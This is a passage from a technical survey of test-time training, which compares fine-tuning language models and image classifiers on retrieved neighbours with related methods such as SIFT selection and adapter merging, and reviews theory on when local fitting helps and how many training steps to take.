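In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before the rest were introduced. After a tenth of a pass through the new data, accuracy on the new classes was 46.2% with temporary fine-tuning, 31.6% with label blending and 16.2% with ordinary training of the last layer. Temporary fine-tuning was about three points less accurate than ordinary training on the old classes. The experiment did not test covariate shift, because adding classes changes the labelling rule.

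In language modelling, neither fine-tuning nor blending was better on both benchmarks. Blending in recent words lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 65.9 to 51.3, while fine-tuning lowered it to 56.0. On Penn Treebank, a smaller collection, blending lowered it from 59.6 to 55.3 and fine-tuning to 54.3.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) reports two later criticisms. The first is that the stored representations come from different stages of training, so older ones no longer match those of new inputs. A frozen predictor avoids this problem because its datastore can use the final weights for every entry. The second, which still applies to a frozen predictor, is that the network was not trained to adapt well, although it has to adapt for every test input.

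### Fine-tuning a language model for each test text

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned whole language models in this way. Their datastore was the training set of the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources that include web pages, books, code and e-mails. It holds 210 million sequences, most of them complete documents, and takes up 1.3 terabytes. For each test text, the system works as follows:

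1. Compute a representation of the text with a separate network that Hardt and Sun had trained on the Pile.
2. Retrieve the 50 sequences with the closest representations.
3. Starting with the nearest, take one gradient step on each sequence, using the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. If a sequence is too long for the model, split it into chunks and take one step on each.
4. Predict the test text with the updated model.
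5. Reset the weights to their original values.

Training on the neighbours from farthest to nearest gave significantly worse results than training from nearest to farthest. This is surprising, since one might expect the most relevant text to help most when the model trains on it last. Hardt and Sun suggest that a large first step on the best example moves the model to a better starting point for the remaining steps. Training on all 50 neighbours at once, for several steps, took much longer and did not significantly improve the results. They used each model's default optimiser and learning rate, without tuning any settings.

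The table gives results in bits per byte, which is the log loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. For a given collection, this is proportional to the average log loss, and lower is better. The results are for GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on the whole Pile and on eight of its sources. The table also includes three alternatives to fine-tuning on neighbours.

| Text | Frozen model | Neighbours in the prompt | Label blending | Dynamic evaluation | Fine-tuning on neighbours |
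|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| GitHub code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
| Enron e-mails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
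| YouTube subtitles | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 21% on the whole Pile and by 74% on code, but raised it by 4% on BookCorpus2, a collection of novels. Two programs that use the same library can share many lines, while novels in the same genre may not have enough in common to be useful neighbours.

All three alternatives had handicaps. Putting the neighbours in the prompt works best if the model was trained to use retrieved text, and GPT-2 was not. Its prompt also holds only about a thousand tokens, so most of the neighbours' text didn't fit. The blending baseline is a much weaker version of the nearest-neighbour language model, which searches for similar contexts at every token. Searching for every token of the Pile required too much computation, so Hardt and Sun retrieved documents once per test text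 and mixed the documents' overall token frequencies into the model's predictions. The best weight for these frequencies was only 2%. The table therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning beats label blending in its usual form.

Dynamic evaluation fine-tunes the model on the first half of the test text, without a datastore, and scores it on the second half. Its column therefore isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the method had the lowest loss on Gutenberg books, subtitles and BookCorpus2. In a novel, the preceding chapters may be the best guide to the next one. Hardt and Sun point out that a system could take a first step on the text at hand and further steps on its neighbours.

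### Leakage and near-duplicates

In the main experiments, the system used the whole test text to find the neighbours and then predicted that same text. The choice of neighbours could therefore reveal something about the words it had to predict. In practice, a system would have only the beginning of the text to search with.

To test whether searching with the same text they scored affected the results, Hardt and Sun cut each test text in half, used the first half to find neighbours and scored only the second. For the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuning reduced the loss on the whole Pile to 83% of its original value, compared with 82% in the main experiment. Results for individual sources typically changed by less than 1%.

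The split doesn't rule out copies, however. If the datastore contains a near-copy of a test document, searching with the first half will find the copy, which also contains the second half. In a sample of 10,000 texts from the Pile's validation set, about 4% had an almost exact match in the datastore. If those texts are typical in length and difficulty, predicting them perfectly would lower the average loss by only about 4%, so copies can't explain most of a 21% reduction. They could explain much more of the result on code, because programmers copy files and licence notices from project to project.

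Retrieving a copy of the test input is no problem for a system in use, since the answer is still right. But a right answer obtained this way is evidence of a good search engine, and only weak evidence about whether neighbours help with new inputs.

### New information or better use of old information

GPT-2's training data was web pages and included little of the Pile's code. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on 50 programs similar to an input corrects the model for that input, but also supplies material it lacked. On web pages, which resemble its training data, the improvement was only 8%.

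The 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo helps to separate the two effects. Its developers trained it on the entire Pile, so the datastore contains nothing new for it. In *Reproducibility Report*, Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025) repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours instead of 50. The table gives the loss after fine-tuning as a percentage of the frozen model's loss, for both the original experiment and the repeat.

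| Text | GPT-2-large, 50 neighbours | GPT-2-large, 20 neighbours | GPT-Neo, 50 neighbours | GPT-Neo, 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 26 | 27 | 75 | 73 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 59 | 65 | 101 | 113 |
| Mathematics problems | 70 | 72 | 101 | 101 |

On parliamentary proceedings and mathematics, GPT-2-large improved a great deal but GPT-Neo did not improve at all, so most of GPT-2-large's gain there probably came from new information. On code, GPT-Neo's loss still fell by about a quarter, although it had already trained on everything in the datastore. This was a small absolute change, from 0.42 bits per byte to about 0.31. GPT-2-large's loss on code fell by 1.44 bits per byte but was still higher than the frozen GPT-Neo's.

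In the translation experiments described earlier, nearly all of the gain also required data from the new domains. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo is harder to interpret because the models also differ in size and GPT-Neo had less error left to remove.

A more direct comparison comes from Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on an entire collection of text, in a single pass, and compared it with neighbour fine-tuning on 100 documents from the same collection. Both methods could draw on the same text, so any advantage of the second came from concentrating on the neighbours. These are the perplexities:

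| Model and text | Frozen | One pass over the whole collection | Fine-tuning on 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 8.67 | 7.85 | 7.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wikipedia | 8.57 | 7.70 | 7.23 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Python code | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Python code | 2.34 | 2.32 | 2.18 |

Training once on the whole collection gave 65–74% of the improvement from neighbour fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but only 11–18% on Python code. Most of the benefit on code therefore required the neighbours of the particular input. Several passes over the collection might have narrowed the gap, but fine-tuning on just 100 neighbours still did better than one pass over all of its millions of documents.

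### What the reproduction adds

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the main pattern with the small GPT-2. Its loss fell to 51% of the original value on code, 69% on e-mails and 75% on mathematics, but only to 93% on Wikipedia and 96% on books. The original study had reached 36% on code with 50 neighbours. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to using fewer neighbours, although GPT-2-large did almost as well with 20 as with 50.

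The 13% increase in loss for GPT-Neo on parliamentary proceedings comes from only 31 test documents, but it still suggests that fine-tuning can harm a model that already predicts the material well. Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, may be part of the reason. It rescales each gradient according to the size of recent gradients, so the steps don't necessarily shrink when the model has little left to learn.

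Zhou and colleagues also tried a newer model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose developers had trained it to reason through problems step by step. Its loss on the mathematics collection fell by 22%, while GPT-Neo's rose by 1%. The difference is hard to interpret, because the developers did not disclose the training data and the model may not have trained on the Pile. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that training in reasoning and chat may have moved the model away from the collection's style, in which case a few gradient steps could lower the loss just by restoring that style. The test measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it solved more problems.

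### Choosing neighbours that are not redundant

Fifty neighbours can contain much less than fifty examples' worth of information because they may repeat one another. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, give the example of a question about Michael Jordan's age and the number of his children. Of the two nearest sentences in their small datastore, one gives his age in years and the other gives his date of birth. A better pair would include a sentence about his children, even though that sentence is less similar to the question than either of these.

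Their method, SIFT, chooses examples that together leave as little uncertainty as possible about the test input. It measures similarity by the dot product of two representations, each scaled to length 1. For a test input $x$ and a set $X$ of chosen examples, the remaining uncertainty is

$$\sigma_X^2(x)=1-\mathbf k^\top(K+\lambda' I)^{-1}\mathbf k ,$$

where $\mathbf k$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the chosen examples, and $K$ lists their similarities with one another. This is the variance that a Gaussian process would assign to its prediction at $x$. It doesn't depend on the labels, so the system can compute it before any training. SIFT starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that reduces $\sigma_X^2(x)$ the most.

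Suppose that example A has a similarity of 0.8 to the test input, that B has a similarity of 0.5, and that A and B have nothing in common. With $\lambda'=0.01$, choosing A lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.366. Adding an exact copy of A lowers it only to 0.363, but adding B lowers it to 0.119. Nearest-neighbour retrieval would take the copy, because its similarity is higher, and SIFT would take B. In general, SIFT prefers an unrelated example B to a second copy of A when

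$$s_B^2>\frac{\lambda'}{2+\lambda'}\,s_A^2 ,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their similarities to the test input. At $\lambda'=0.01$, B needs only about 7% of A's similarity. A larger $\lambda'$ favours relevance over variety, and a very large one makes SIFT choose the nearest neighbour again and again.

Hübotter and colleagues proved that the uncertainty falls towards the lowest level that the datastore allows, a guarantee that nearest-neighbour retrieval lacks. This minimum is the squared length of the part of the test input's representation that no combination of stored examples can reproduce. If a shift produces inputs with entirely new features, this part may be large, and then no choice of neighbours can remove the uncertainty. The link between $\sigma_X$ and actual error assumes that the correct scores are a linear function of the representation, which is only approximately true for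 a language model.

To save time, SIFT chooses its 50 examples from the 200 nearest neighbours. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on a version of the Pile without the copyrighted sources, using the small GPT-2 and 1,812 test sequences. The numbers are again percentages of the frozen model's loss.

| Text | 50 nearest neighbours | SIFT | Nearest neighbour 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.3 | 73.5 | 133.3 |
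| Grant summaries | 84.9 | 53.8 | 91.6 |
| US patents | 80.3 | 62.9 | 108.8 |
| GitHub code | 42.1 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66.3 | 62.7 | 121.2 |
| Web pages | 90.4 | 87.5 | 148.8 |
| Court opinions | 64.1 | 64.0 | 122.4 |
| Mathematics problems | 69.6 | 69.7 | 121.8 |

The gain over nearest neighbours averaged 4.8 percentage points but varied widely between sources. It exceeded 10 points for grant summaries, patents, code and e-mails, though the e-mail result is uncertain, and was below 4 points for the other nine sources. Ordinary retrieval returns many near-copies for grants, patents and code, probably because they contain a lot of standard wording.

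The last column shows the worst case of redundancy. Training 50 times on the single nearest neighbour made the model a third worse than with no correction. But repetition isn't always harmful. SIFT can choose the same example more than once, and for some test inputs it chose the same one every time. On those inputs it did much better than training on 50 different neighbours.

Newer models also improved. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.640 to 0.557 bits per byte, a 13% reduction. With SIFT, the 1-billion-parameter model of the same family reached 0.606, better than the frozen 3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on the selected examples worked at least about as well as putting them in the prompt, and more than 25% better on mathematics and code. As in Hardt and Sun's comparison, the prompt contained only as much of the text as would fit. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, so it is unclear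 how much a much larger model would gain.

### The cost of a new model for every input

Each correction requires a search followed by training. Hardt and Sun's datastore took up 2.1 terabytes including the representations, and 180 servers searched it in 1.35 seconds on average. Training usually takes longer than the search. Zhou and colleagues used 20 neighbours and an older graphics card, and needed 13 seconds per test text on Wikipedia and 21 seconds on GitHub for the small GPT-2. Books took 12 minutes per text because each neighbour can be a whole book and the system takes a training step on every chunk. GPT-Neo took 93 seconds per mathematics text on a faster card.

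Training also uses more memory than prediction, since it stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Each input gets its own weights, so a server can't simply batch many users' inputs through one shared model.

The easiest saving is to stop early. Hardt and Sun found that 20 neighbours gave most of the improvement for less than half the cost of 50. Hübotter and colleagues went further and let SIFT choose the number of steps for each input. Their rule approximates the improvement after $n$ steps by $1/\sigma_n$, where $\sigma_n$ is the remaining uncertainty, and stops before step $n$ if

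$$\sigma_n>\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer fine-tuning steps. With $\alpha=0.05$, an input whose uncertainty levels off at 0.5 gets 40 steps, and one whose uncertainty levels off at 0.2 gets 100. The rule therefore spends less time on inputs for which the datastore has little useful data. The uncertainty predicts the loss after fine-tuning only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.4. It is computed from a separate embedding network and does not reflect how good the language model already is.

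Bertolissi and colleagues moved the training to an earlier stage. Before any test input arrives, their method divides the datastore into clusters of similar documents, usually 100, and trains a small adapter on each. An adapter is a compact set of changes to the network's weights. At test time, the method does the following:

1. Compare the test input's representation with the average representation of each cluster.
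2. Turn the similarities $s_j$ into weights proportional to $e^{s_j/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly they favour the closest cluster.
3. Subtract a small threshold from every weight, drop the adapters whose weights fall below zero, and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Average the remaining adapters with these weights, add the result to the network and predict.

With $\beta=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.01, the adapters for clusters with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 get weights of 0.74, 0.26 and 0.

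With ten adapters, these steps took about 115 milliseconds, roughly the time the model needs to generate 20 tokens. A hundred gradient steps on the same model would take about 15 seconds. For Llama-3.2-1B, merging was about as accurate as neighbour fine-tuning. On Wikipedia, merging ten adapters gave a perplexity of 7.51, slightly better than the 7.56 of fine-tuning. Bertolissi and colleagues suggest that this is because each adapter trains on thousands of documents, while fine-tuning uses only 100. On Python code, merging reached 2.49 and fine-tuning 2.44. The difference on code was larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where fine-tuning lowered the frozen model's perplexity from 2.34 to 2.18. Merging lowered it only to 2.29, about 30% of that improvement.

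Averaging the outputs of the ten adapted models instead of their weights gave 2.46 for Llama on code, but it requires running the model ten times for every token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, merging raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.0%, a much smaller gain than in predicting text.

Bertolissi and colleagues also bounded the difference between the two methods. Suppose that an adapter's cluster contains at least one of the test input's neighbours. After $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, its output differs from that of neighbour fine-tuning by at most

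$$\eta\,T\,L\,G\,\bigl(\text{diameter of the neighbourhood}+\text{diameter of the cluster}\bigr),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the output changes with the weights and $G$ how quickly the gradients change with the training example. Smaller clusters make the bound tighter, but they require more adapters. Each adapter for Llama-3.2-1B takes up 172 megabytes, so 100 need about 17 gigabytes of storage and 1,000 need 172. In their tests, 100 adapters did much better than ten, and 1,000 brought no further improvement.

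Merging also has no built-in way to reduce the adapters' effect when the test input is far from everything in the datastore, because the weights always sum to 1 and depend only on the differences between similarities. In the example above, an input with similarities of 0.1, 0.0 and −0.4 would get the same two adapters, with the same weights, as the input with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3.

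## Why fine-tuning on nearby data helps, and how far to take it

Part of the gain from neighbour fine-tuning comes from text the model has never seen. But GPT-Neo also improved on code from its own training set, so new text can't be the whole explanation.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes the remaining benefit as an increase in effective capacity. An ordinary model has to handle every possible input, but a temporary copy only has to handle the current one. Several theories make this idea precise under different assumptions, and only one of them leads to a rule for when to stop training.

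### A simple function near each input

The straight line in the running example can't follow $x^2$ over the whole of $[0,1]$, but a separate line for each short interval follows it closely. Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models*, turned this observation into a bound for classifiers. Their method retrieves the training examples within a distance $r$ of the test input, fits a model from a simple class to those examples alone, and predicts with it. The bound limits how much worse this can be than the best function in a complex class fitted to the whole distribution. It has three parts:

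$$\bigl(\varepsilon_{\mathcal X}+\varepsilon_{\text{loc}}\bigr)\;+\;\bigl(M_{\text{loc}}(r)+M_{\text{global}}(r)\bigr)\;+\;\text{sampling error}.$$

- **Simplicity.** $\varepsilon_{\mathcal X}$ is the loss from replacing the complex function near $x$ with a simple one, such as a short line for a piece of a curve. $\varepsilon_{\text{loc}}$ is the further loss from using the same simple class everywhere.
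- **Distance.** The two $M$ terms limit the difference between the loss at the test input and the average loss in the region around it.
- **Sampling error.** The local model learns from a limited number of neighbours, $N$. This part shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, and it is larger for a more flexible local model.

For functions that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and whose scores never exceed $B$, the distance term is

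$$M(r)=2L_\ell\Bigl(Lr+\bigl(\max\{Lr,2B\}-Lr\bigr)\,c\,(2L_{\text{true}}\,r)^{\alpha}\Bigr),$$

where $L_\ell$ and $L_{\text{true}}$ are the corresponding limits on how fast the loss and the true function change. The first piece, $Lr$, applies to ordinary inputs, whose scores differ from their neighbours' by at most that much. The second piece allows for inputs close to a boundary between classes, where the neighbours may have a different label. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ describe how common such inputs are.

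The first two parts grow with the radius and the third shrinks, so the best neighbourhood is neither very small nor very large. The running example has the same trade-off under squared loss. With 100 training points spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and a noise variance of 0.04, a line fitted to the points within $r$ of $x=0.5$ misses $x^2$ by $r^2/3$ at $x=0.5$. Noise gives the line's prediction there a variance of 0.04 divided by the number of neighbours.

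| Radius | Neighbours | Error from curvature | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | under 0.00001 | 0.00400 | 0.00400 |
| 0.215 | 43 | 0.00024 | 0.00093 | 0.00117 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.00694 | 0.00040 | 0.00734 |

The last row is the ordinary global line. A radius of about 0.215 is close to the best and cuts the error to a sixth.

A complex global model could also follow the curve, but it has more to estimate from the training set, which adds error. Basu and colleagues argue that a simple local model can be more accurate if this added error exceeds the local model's errors from simplicity and distance. They compare only upper limits on these errors, so their argument doesn't prove that the local model will be more accurate.

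The bound also assumes that some true function determines every label exactly. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a test label could disagree with its neighbours' labels anywhere, not just near a class boundary, and $M(r)$ would no longer limit the loss. The bound further assumes that the number of neighbours an input has does not depend on how close it is to a class boundary. Finally, it assumes that the training examples and test inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not directly cover covariate shift.

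Their experiments used an artificial dataset in which each cluster had its own linear boundary, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. In all three, accuracy fell when the local model had too few or too many neighbours. Having too many lowered accuracy more for linear models than for small neural networks, as the simplicity term predicts.

Basu and colleagues also fine-tuned MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, on the neighbours of each ImageNet test image. Its accuracy rose from 65.80% to 82.78%, while the best published single model at the time, which was much larger, reached 90.45%. Local simplicity may not account for all of this gain. They found the neighbours using features from ALIGN, a separate pre-trained network, and those features may have added information about the images that MobileNetV3 lacked. Measuring the accuracy of a plain vote among the same neighbours would help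 separate the two effects.

A model fitted only to the neighbours ignores the rest of the training set, which is a serious handicap where neighbours are scarce. Basu and colleagues therefore also considered a two-stage method, which learns a representation from all the data and then fits a simple model on top of it for each test input. This method is closer to neighbour fine-tuning. Their bound for the local fitting step is useful only if replacing one training example barely changes the representation of any input. *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models* (Basu, Rawat and Zaheer, 2024) later added a separate error term for a system that learns which examples to retrieve.

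### More concepts than one output layer can separate

It is less obvious why a network with millions or billions of parameters would lack capacity than why a straight line would. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) proposes an answer based on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, each concept a network recognises, such as fur or wheels, corresponds to a direction in its representation. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap.

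Suppose a representation has two dimensions and four concepts point east, north, west and south. The correct output is +1 for east and west and −1 for north and south. A linear output layer that raises its output for east lowers it by the same amount for west. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it moves all four outputs together. The best single layer outputs zero everywhere and is wrong by 1 on every input. But the neighbours of an east input all point east, so a layer fitted only to them can output +1.

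In general, let an input have $d_1$ possible concepts, of which at most $s$ are present, and let the correct output be a weighted sum of those present. The network's representation has only $d_2$ dimensions, far fewer than $d_1$. Hübotter and colleagues worked out the case in which every small region has its own concept, the concepts point in random directions, and the correct output is always 1. The best single output layer without a constant term then has an average squared error of

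$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}.$$

With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the average error is 0.875, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. Adding a constant term to the layer would fit these particular labels perfectly, but would help little if +1 and −1 labels were about equally common. Without the constant term, the average error is the same for any fixed pattern of +1 and −1 labels.

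The true concepts aren't observable, so Hübotter and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate them. A sparse autoencoder expresses each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The representations were 512-dimensional vectors computed from ImageNet photographs by CLIP, a network trained on images and text. The dictionary had 4,096 directions, and each combination could include 16 of them.

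Each test image had its own linear classifier, fitted to the 50 nearest training images along with a mask that switched off concepts the classifier did not need. The neighbours contained about 180 concepts, and the mask kept about 40. These masked classifiers were 72.64% accurate, while local classifiers fitted to the 512-dimensional reconstructions reached 72.56%. A single classifier for all images reached 71.45% with the concepts and 71.26% with the reconstructions.

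The mask typically dropped about five of the test image's own 16 concepts, so it didn't just select what the image contained. A mask that kept exactly those 16 concepts had an accuracy of only 71.51%.

These results support the claim that few concepts matter near any one input. They are weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning finds those concepts without a mask, which the theory also requires. The masked and ordinary local classifiers agreed on about 89% of images, but fine-tuning improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, so the two could agree this often even if much of their improvement came from different images.

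### The error bound and its assumptions

Hübotter and colleagues used these observations to bound the error of local fitting under squared loss. The bound rests on three main hypotheses:

- Inputs with similar representations also have similar concepts.
- Near the test input, a weighted sum of only about $s$ concepts comes close to the correct output.
- Fine-tuning finds a solution that uses few concepts.

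If the network's features can also express this local solution, then with $k$ neighbours and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the squared error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,s\,\log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

plus terms that measure how far the local solution falls short of the truth. The error of a single global layer approaches 1 as the number of concepts grows, but here that number enters only through a logarithm. Starting from 4,096 concepts with 16 present at a time, doubling the total raises the bound by an eighth. Doubling the number present raises it by three quarters.

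The argument relies heavily on the third hypothesis. For the proof, Hübotter and colleagues replaced ordinary fine-tuning with an idealised method that can only choose solutions with few concepts. The first two hypotheses limit the size of the neighbourhood, since more neighbours reduce the noise but also bring in concepts unrelated to the test input.

Local fitting also works poorly when neighbours look similar but don't share the relevant concepts. Suppose a fifth concept in the compass example points almost due east but has a correct output of −1. The neighbours of an east input now include examples of both concepts. An output layer needs very large weights to separate them, which a few training steps won't produce, so the copy ends up with the same kind of compromise as the global layer.

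The bound is also proportional to the label noise. Hübotter and colleagues warn that local fitting may converge slowly, or not at all, if the noise is large.

### Gains without a distribution shift

In the main ImageNet experiment, Hübotter and colleagues used the original CLIP representations, without the autoencoder. They started from a linear classifier trained on the whole training set and, for each test image, fine-tuned it on the 600 nearest training images. Accuracy rose from 78.33% to 79.39%. On the MNIST handwritten digits, fine-tuning the last layer of a small network raised accuracy from 98.57% to 99.01%.

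They then picked ten of these local output layers at random and applied each to the whole test set. Accuracy fell to 77.04% on ImageNet and 36.38% on MNIST, so the local layers had specialised. On ImageNet, however, a layer adapted to a single photograph lost only 1.3 points on average across all 1,000 classes. If specialising means losing knowledge that the current input doesn't need, the ImageNet layers had lost little.

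The theory predicts that larger networks gain less because their concepts overlap less. Hübotter and colleagues observed this on both image datasets and text from the Pile. The largest text models they could fine-tune had seven billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in much larger ones. The gain tended to grow slightly with more training data, which makes the neighbourhoods richer. On MNIST, fine-tuning the whole network worked no better than fine-tuning the last layer, which fits the idea that the fine-tuned copy reweights existing features and does not need to learn new ones.

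In the image experiments, the training and test images came from the same distribution, and the neighbours came from the training set, so fine-tuning helped even though there was no shift to correct. A gain in accuracy on shifted inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning repaired damage from the shift. The same is true of residual correction, which also lowered the average error on source inputs in the running example. To attribute a gain to correcting the shift, one also has to measure the gain on unshifted inputs and compare the two.

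Fine-tuning sometimes improved accuracy without improving the predicted probabilities. With a slightly deeper ImageNet classifier, it raised the average log loss on the test images. It lowered the loss only when Hübotter and colleagues excluded images that both the original and the fine-tuned classifier got wrong. They attribute the increase to noisy labels that no model could predict. But excluding those images also removes the cases where overconfidence raises the loss most, and 50 passes over the same 100 neighbours could easily make a classifier overconfident.

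### Fine-tuning as a weighted sum of residuals

Neither theory gives a number of training steps. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) derives one from a linear approximation. If the trainable weights change by a small amount $\theta$, the output at $x$ changes by about $\phi(x)\cdot\theta$, where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Two inputs have similar gradients if any small change in the weights changes their outputs by about the same amount.

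Suppose that we train on $n$ labelled examples with residuals $r_1,\dots,r_n$, using squared loss and a step size of $\rho$. The first step changes the weights by $\rho\sum_i r_i\,\phi(x_i)$, so the output at the test input changes by

$$\rho\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\;\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x).$$

This is a form of residual correction in which the weights come from the similarity of gradients. Unlike the weights in an average, they don't have to sum to 1, and some may be negative.

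Each later step does the same with the remaining residuals. Let $K$ be the matrix of gradient similarities among the examples, $K_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$. Each step multiplies the vector of residuals by $I-\rho K$, so after $T$ steps the residuals are $(I-\rho K)^T r$.

The eigenvectors of $K$ make this easier to interpret. Each is a pattern of residuals across the examples, called a mode, that training reduces at a constant rate. If the mode has eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step leaves a fraction $1-\rho\lambda$ of it. After $T$ steps, training has therefore fitted the share

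$$g_T(\lambda)=1-(1-\rho\lambda)^T .$$

The function $g_T$ is the filter that $T$ training steps apply to the residuals. Patterns shared by many similar examples have large eigenvalues, and training fits them first. At the test input, the correction is $k_x^\top q_T(K)\,r$, where $k_x$ lists the similarities between the test input's gradient and those of the examples, and $q_T(\lambda)=g_T(\lambda)/\lambda$.

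To find the best possible filter, Wakayama assumes that the true residuals follow a Gaussian process. Their covariance is $\tau^2$ times the similarity of their gradients, and the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The best correction then has the same form as RIO's, with

$$q_*(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\lambda+\lambda_*},\qquad \lambda_*=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The noise ratio $\lambda_*$ is high when the labels are noisy or the network has little error to correct. On average, $T$ steps give a better prediction than no update exactly when

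$$\sum_i a_i\bigl(q_T(\lambda_i)-q_*(\lambda_i)\bigr)^2<\sum_i a_i\,q_*(\lambda_i)^2 .$$

The weight $a_i=(\tau^2\lambda_i+\sigma^2)(u_i\cdot k_x)^2$, where $u_i$ is the eigenvector, is large for modes that strongly affect the prediction at the test input $x$. Fitting a pattern in the examples therefore helps only if that pattern also matters for the prediction at $x$.

For a single mode, the condition becomes

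$$g_T(\lambda)<\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_*}.$$

The best share to fit is $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda_*)$, and fine-tuning helps as long as it fits less than twice that share. The same rule held for the strength of a residual correction, whose best value is $\alpha^*$. With a suitably small step size, the share fitted after $T$ steps, $g_T$, stays below 1, so no finite number of steps does harm if the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is at least as large as the noise ratio $\lambda_*$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, training for too long makes the prediction worse than no update at all.

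### When to stop

Take one mode with an eigenvalue of 1, a step size of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 1. This could be a single stored example at the test input, whose true residual and label noise both have variance 1. If fine-tuning adds a fraction $g$ of the observed residual, the expected squared error is $(1-g)^2+g^2$, not counting noise in the test label.

| Steps | Share of the residual added | Expected squared error |
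|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.883 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

One training step is optimal. Unlimited training removes all of the network's error but adds just as much error from label noise, so it is no better than no training.

More neighbours make longer training safer. If $k$ neighbours all have the same gradient as the test input, scaled to length 1, their shared residual is a mode with eigenvalue $k$. Unlimited fine-tuning helps when this eigenvalue exceeds the noise ratio, which is the noise variance divided by the squared true residual. At $x=0.95$ in the running example, the ratio is $0.04/0.0142 \approx 2.8$, so unlimited fine-tuning helps with ten neighbours but hurts with two. This agrees with the earlier results for full residual correction.

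It may also explain the worst result in the SIFT experiments, where training GPT-2 50 times on the single nearest neighbour raised its loss by a third. With each repetition, the model fits the peculiarities of that one example more closely, and no other examples average them out.

A number of steps that works well on the source may be wrong for the target. Suppose that, in the one-example case, the network is less accurate in the new region, so the covariate shift triples the variance of the true residual while the label noise stays the same. The noise ratio then falls to one third, and the optimal number of steps rises from one to two. Two steps give an expected error of 0.75, compared with 1 for one step. Wakayama proved that, in a simple case of this kind, no fixed number of steps can be optimal for two different noise ratios.

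Even a single test input may involve modes that need different amounts of training. With the original noise ratio of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the correction along a mode with eigenvalue 0.1 works best after two steps and does more harm than good after four.

Systems often update only the last layer or a small adapter, and more training also can't remove any part of the error that those weights are unable to correct. In a small experiment, Wakayama compared ways of choosing which of a language model's attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) to update. Heads chosen for their effect on the test prediction consistently did better than random ones. Heads chosen without regard to the test input tended to fit the labelled examples better, but this often did not improve the test prediction.

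### Setting the number of steps from the residuals

The best number of steps depends on the noise ratio, which is unknown, but the residuals contain evidence about it. If they are much larger than label noise alone would make them, the network has errors worth correcting. Wakayama uses this to choose $T$ separately for each test input. The rule minimises

$$\log\det\Sigma_T+r^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}r,\qquad \Sigma_T=\sigma^2(I-\rho K)^{-T}.$$

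Apart from constants, this is the negative log-probability of the residuals under the Gaussian model for which $T$ steps would be the ideal amount of training. With one example, the minimum is where $2^T=r^2/\sigma^2$. There is no training if the squared residual is at most the noise variance, one step if it is twice the noise variance, and two steps if it is four times the noise variance. Wakayama proved that choosing $T$ this way does not seriously overfit the residuals. The guarantee covers how well the Gaussian model describes the residuals, but not the error at the test input.

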